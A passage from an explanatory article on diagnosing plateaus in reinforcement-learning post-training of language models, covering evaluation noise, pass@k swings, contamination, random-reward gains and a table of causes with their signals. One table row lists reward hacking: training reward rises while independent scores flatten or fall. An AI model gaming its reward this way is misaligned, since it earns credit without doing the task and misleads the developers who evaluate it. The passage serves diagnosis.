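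Noise can also create a peak and a decline. Suppose a policy has stopped changing and a developer evaluates ten checkpoints on AIME with 32 answers per question. The best of the ten scores will be about 2.5 points above the true level on average, so the run will seem to have peaked and then declined. With one answer per question, the false peak would be about 14 points above the true level.

In *What Broke & Why* (full title *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*), Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking of models changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. For a model that is right half the time, that expansion reduces the standard error from 8.3 points to 2.2. When a result will not reproduce, his first checks include the sample size, the sampling settings and the program that extracts the final answer.

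Pass@k is more vulnerable than the average because it depends on rare successes. If a policy solves one of 30 questions once in 128 attempts, that single answer adds 1.7 points to pass@64 but less than 0.03 points to the average. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows the effect in a real run on AIME 2025.

| RL step | Average of 128 answers | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.6 | 41.5 |
| 600 | 11.8 | 35.0 |
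| 700 | 12.5 | 37.3 |
| 800 | 12.7 | 45.7 |

Pass@64 drops sharply at step 600 and recovers by step 800, but the average rises steadily throughout, so the swing is more likely to be noise than a real loss of coverage.

Choosing questions by their scores introduces another error. Labiad and colleagues kept only problems that the large model had failed in all 128 attempts. When they drew 128 fresh answers from the same model, it solved 19% to 20% of these problems at least once. Any policy retested on its own past failures will seem to improve, even without training, and it will seem to get worse on problems chosen because it had solved them. Labiad and colleagues avoided this error by comparing their results with hints to the fresh result instead of to zero. The fresh result varied between batches with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The fluctuations in their plateau are about that size,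 but the ten-point collapse is much larger.

### Contaminated benchmarks and random rewards

More samples do not help if the benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers appeared in the model's pretraining data. RL can then raise the score by making remembered answers more likely, and the score levels off once the policy recalls them reliably. Even meaningless rewards may produce such gains, whereas gains in reasoning should depend on whether the rewards are correct.

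*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on random rewards with training on correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Rewards that contained no information about the answers thus produced nearly three quarters as large a gain as correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

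This is surprising because, if a coin flip decides each reward, no answer has a higher advantage than another on average, so the updates should not push the policy in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping biases the updates towards what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

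*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced sustained gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not, a result that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also recounts.

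*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but not inside Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, a test without such signs, accuracy improved only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Contamination does not explain every gain from random rewards, however. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found such gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to guide learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates on random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. The studies used different prompts, clipping limits and models, so the disagreement is unresolved. There is good support for the narrower conclusion that a rise on MATH-500 with a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that the policy learned from its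 rewards, and that a plateau there is poor evidence about how much it could learn.

Many of the runs in the earlier sections used Qwen models and MATH-500. Memorised answers are less of a problem when comparing two recipes on the same model, because both recipes start with the same ones. To interpret the height of a plateau, a developer can add a control run with random rewards or, better, test on problems written after the model's training data ended.

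### Curves from the laboratories

A new model from a large laboratory usually differs from the last in more than its RL compute. Its higher scores on general benchmarks therefore do not show that RL has no ceiling in practice, although people sometimes cite them as evidence of this. In the ScaleRL experiments, moving to a larger starting model raised the fitted ceiling from 0.61 to 0.71. A laboratory that trained both models until they stopped improving and released them a year apart would report a gain of ten points, even though more RL would not have helped either one.

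To isolate the effect of RL, a developer has to score the same model before and after it. *Olmo 3* does this for a 7-billion-parameter model that went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and then RL.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
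| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

Between the first and last columns, the code score rises by 7.4 points, but RL added only 0.1 of them. On IFEval, RL added more points than the overall gain. Scores on the two AIME tests moved in opposite directions during RL, although both tests have 30 questions of the same kind and Ai2 sampled 32 answers to each question. So even a clean comparison of scores before and after RL needs more than one small test.

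A single before-and-after comparison also cannot show whether the curve was flattening. Showing that requires scores from several points in one run, with the compute used to reach each of them. OpenAI's chart for o1 and Meta's report on Muse Spark come closer to this, but they cannot locate a ceiling beyond the range they cover. The open runs are more informative because their developers published the settings and, for ScaleRL and BroRL, kept training after making a forecast or seeing a plateau.

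Laboratories could make their curves easier to interpret by fixing answer length during evaluation, which would show how much of the gain remains without the longer answers that RL encourages.

### Causes and their signals

The table lists the causes from the earlier sections and how each affects the measurements a developer can take. M marks an effect measured in at least one run. M* marks a repair tested from the first step of a separate run, not as a restart. I marks an inference from how the mechanism works. The entries in a row often come from different models, so a real run may match only part of a row.

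| Cause | Training reward | Independent score | Entropy | Pass@k, large k | Truncation | Response to a restart or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run near its ceiling | flattens (I) | flattens smoothly (M) | falls (M) | flat or falling (I) | stays low (M) | no repair helps (I) |
| Identical rewards within groups | flattens (I) | flattens (M) | no set pattern (I) | flattens (I) | may be high (I) | rises with new training material (M) |
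| Mode collapse | rises, then flattens (M) | flattens early (M) | falls towards zero (M) | falls (M) | no set pattern (I) | higher if entropy is kept up (M*) |
| Interference between problems | holds or rises (I) | falls on tasks left out of training (M) | no set pattern (I) | falls (M) | no set pattern (I) | recovers if lost problems return to training (I) |
| Reward hacking | rises or stays high (M) | flattens or falls (M) | usually falls (I) | falls under a sound grader (I) | depends on the hack (M) | better with a sounder verifier (M*) |
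| Reward from the model's own confidence | rises (M) | rises, then falls (M) | falls (M) | falls (I) | depends on the reward (I) | mostly recovers with a real verifier (M) |
| Unstable updates | flattens or falls (M) | falls (M) | can rise sharply (M) | falls (M) | can rise to about 60% (M) | an earlier checkpoint rescued one model but not another (M) |
| Learning rate too low | flattens (I) | flattens (M) | changes little (I) | changes little (I) | changes little (I) | rises at a constant rate (M) |
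| Noisy or contaminated test | unaffected (I) | erratic, or differs between tests (M) | unaffected (I) | erratic (M) | unaffected (I) | false gains vanish on fresh problems (M) |
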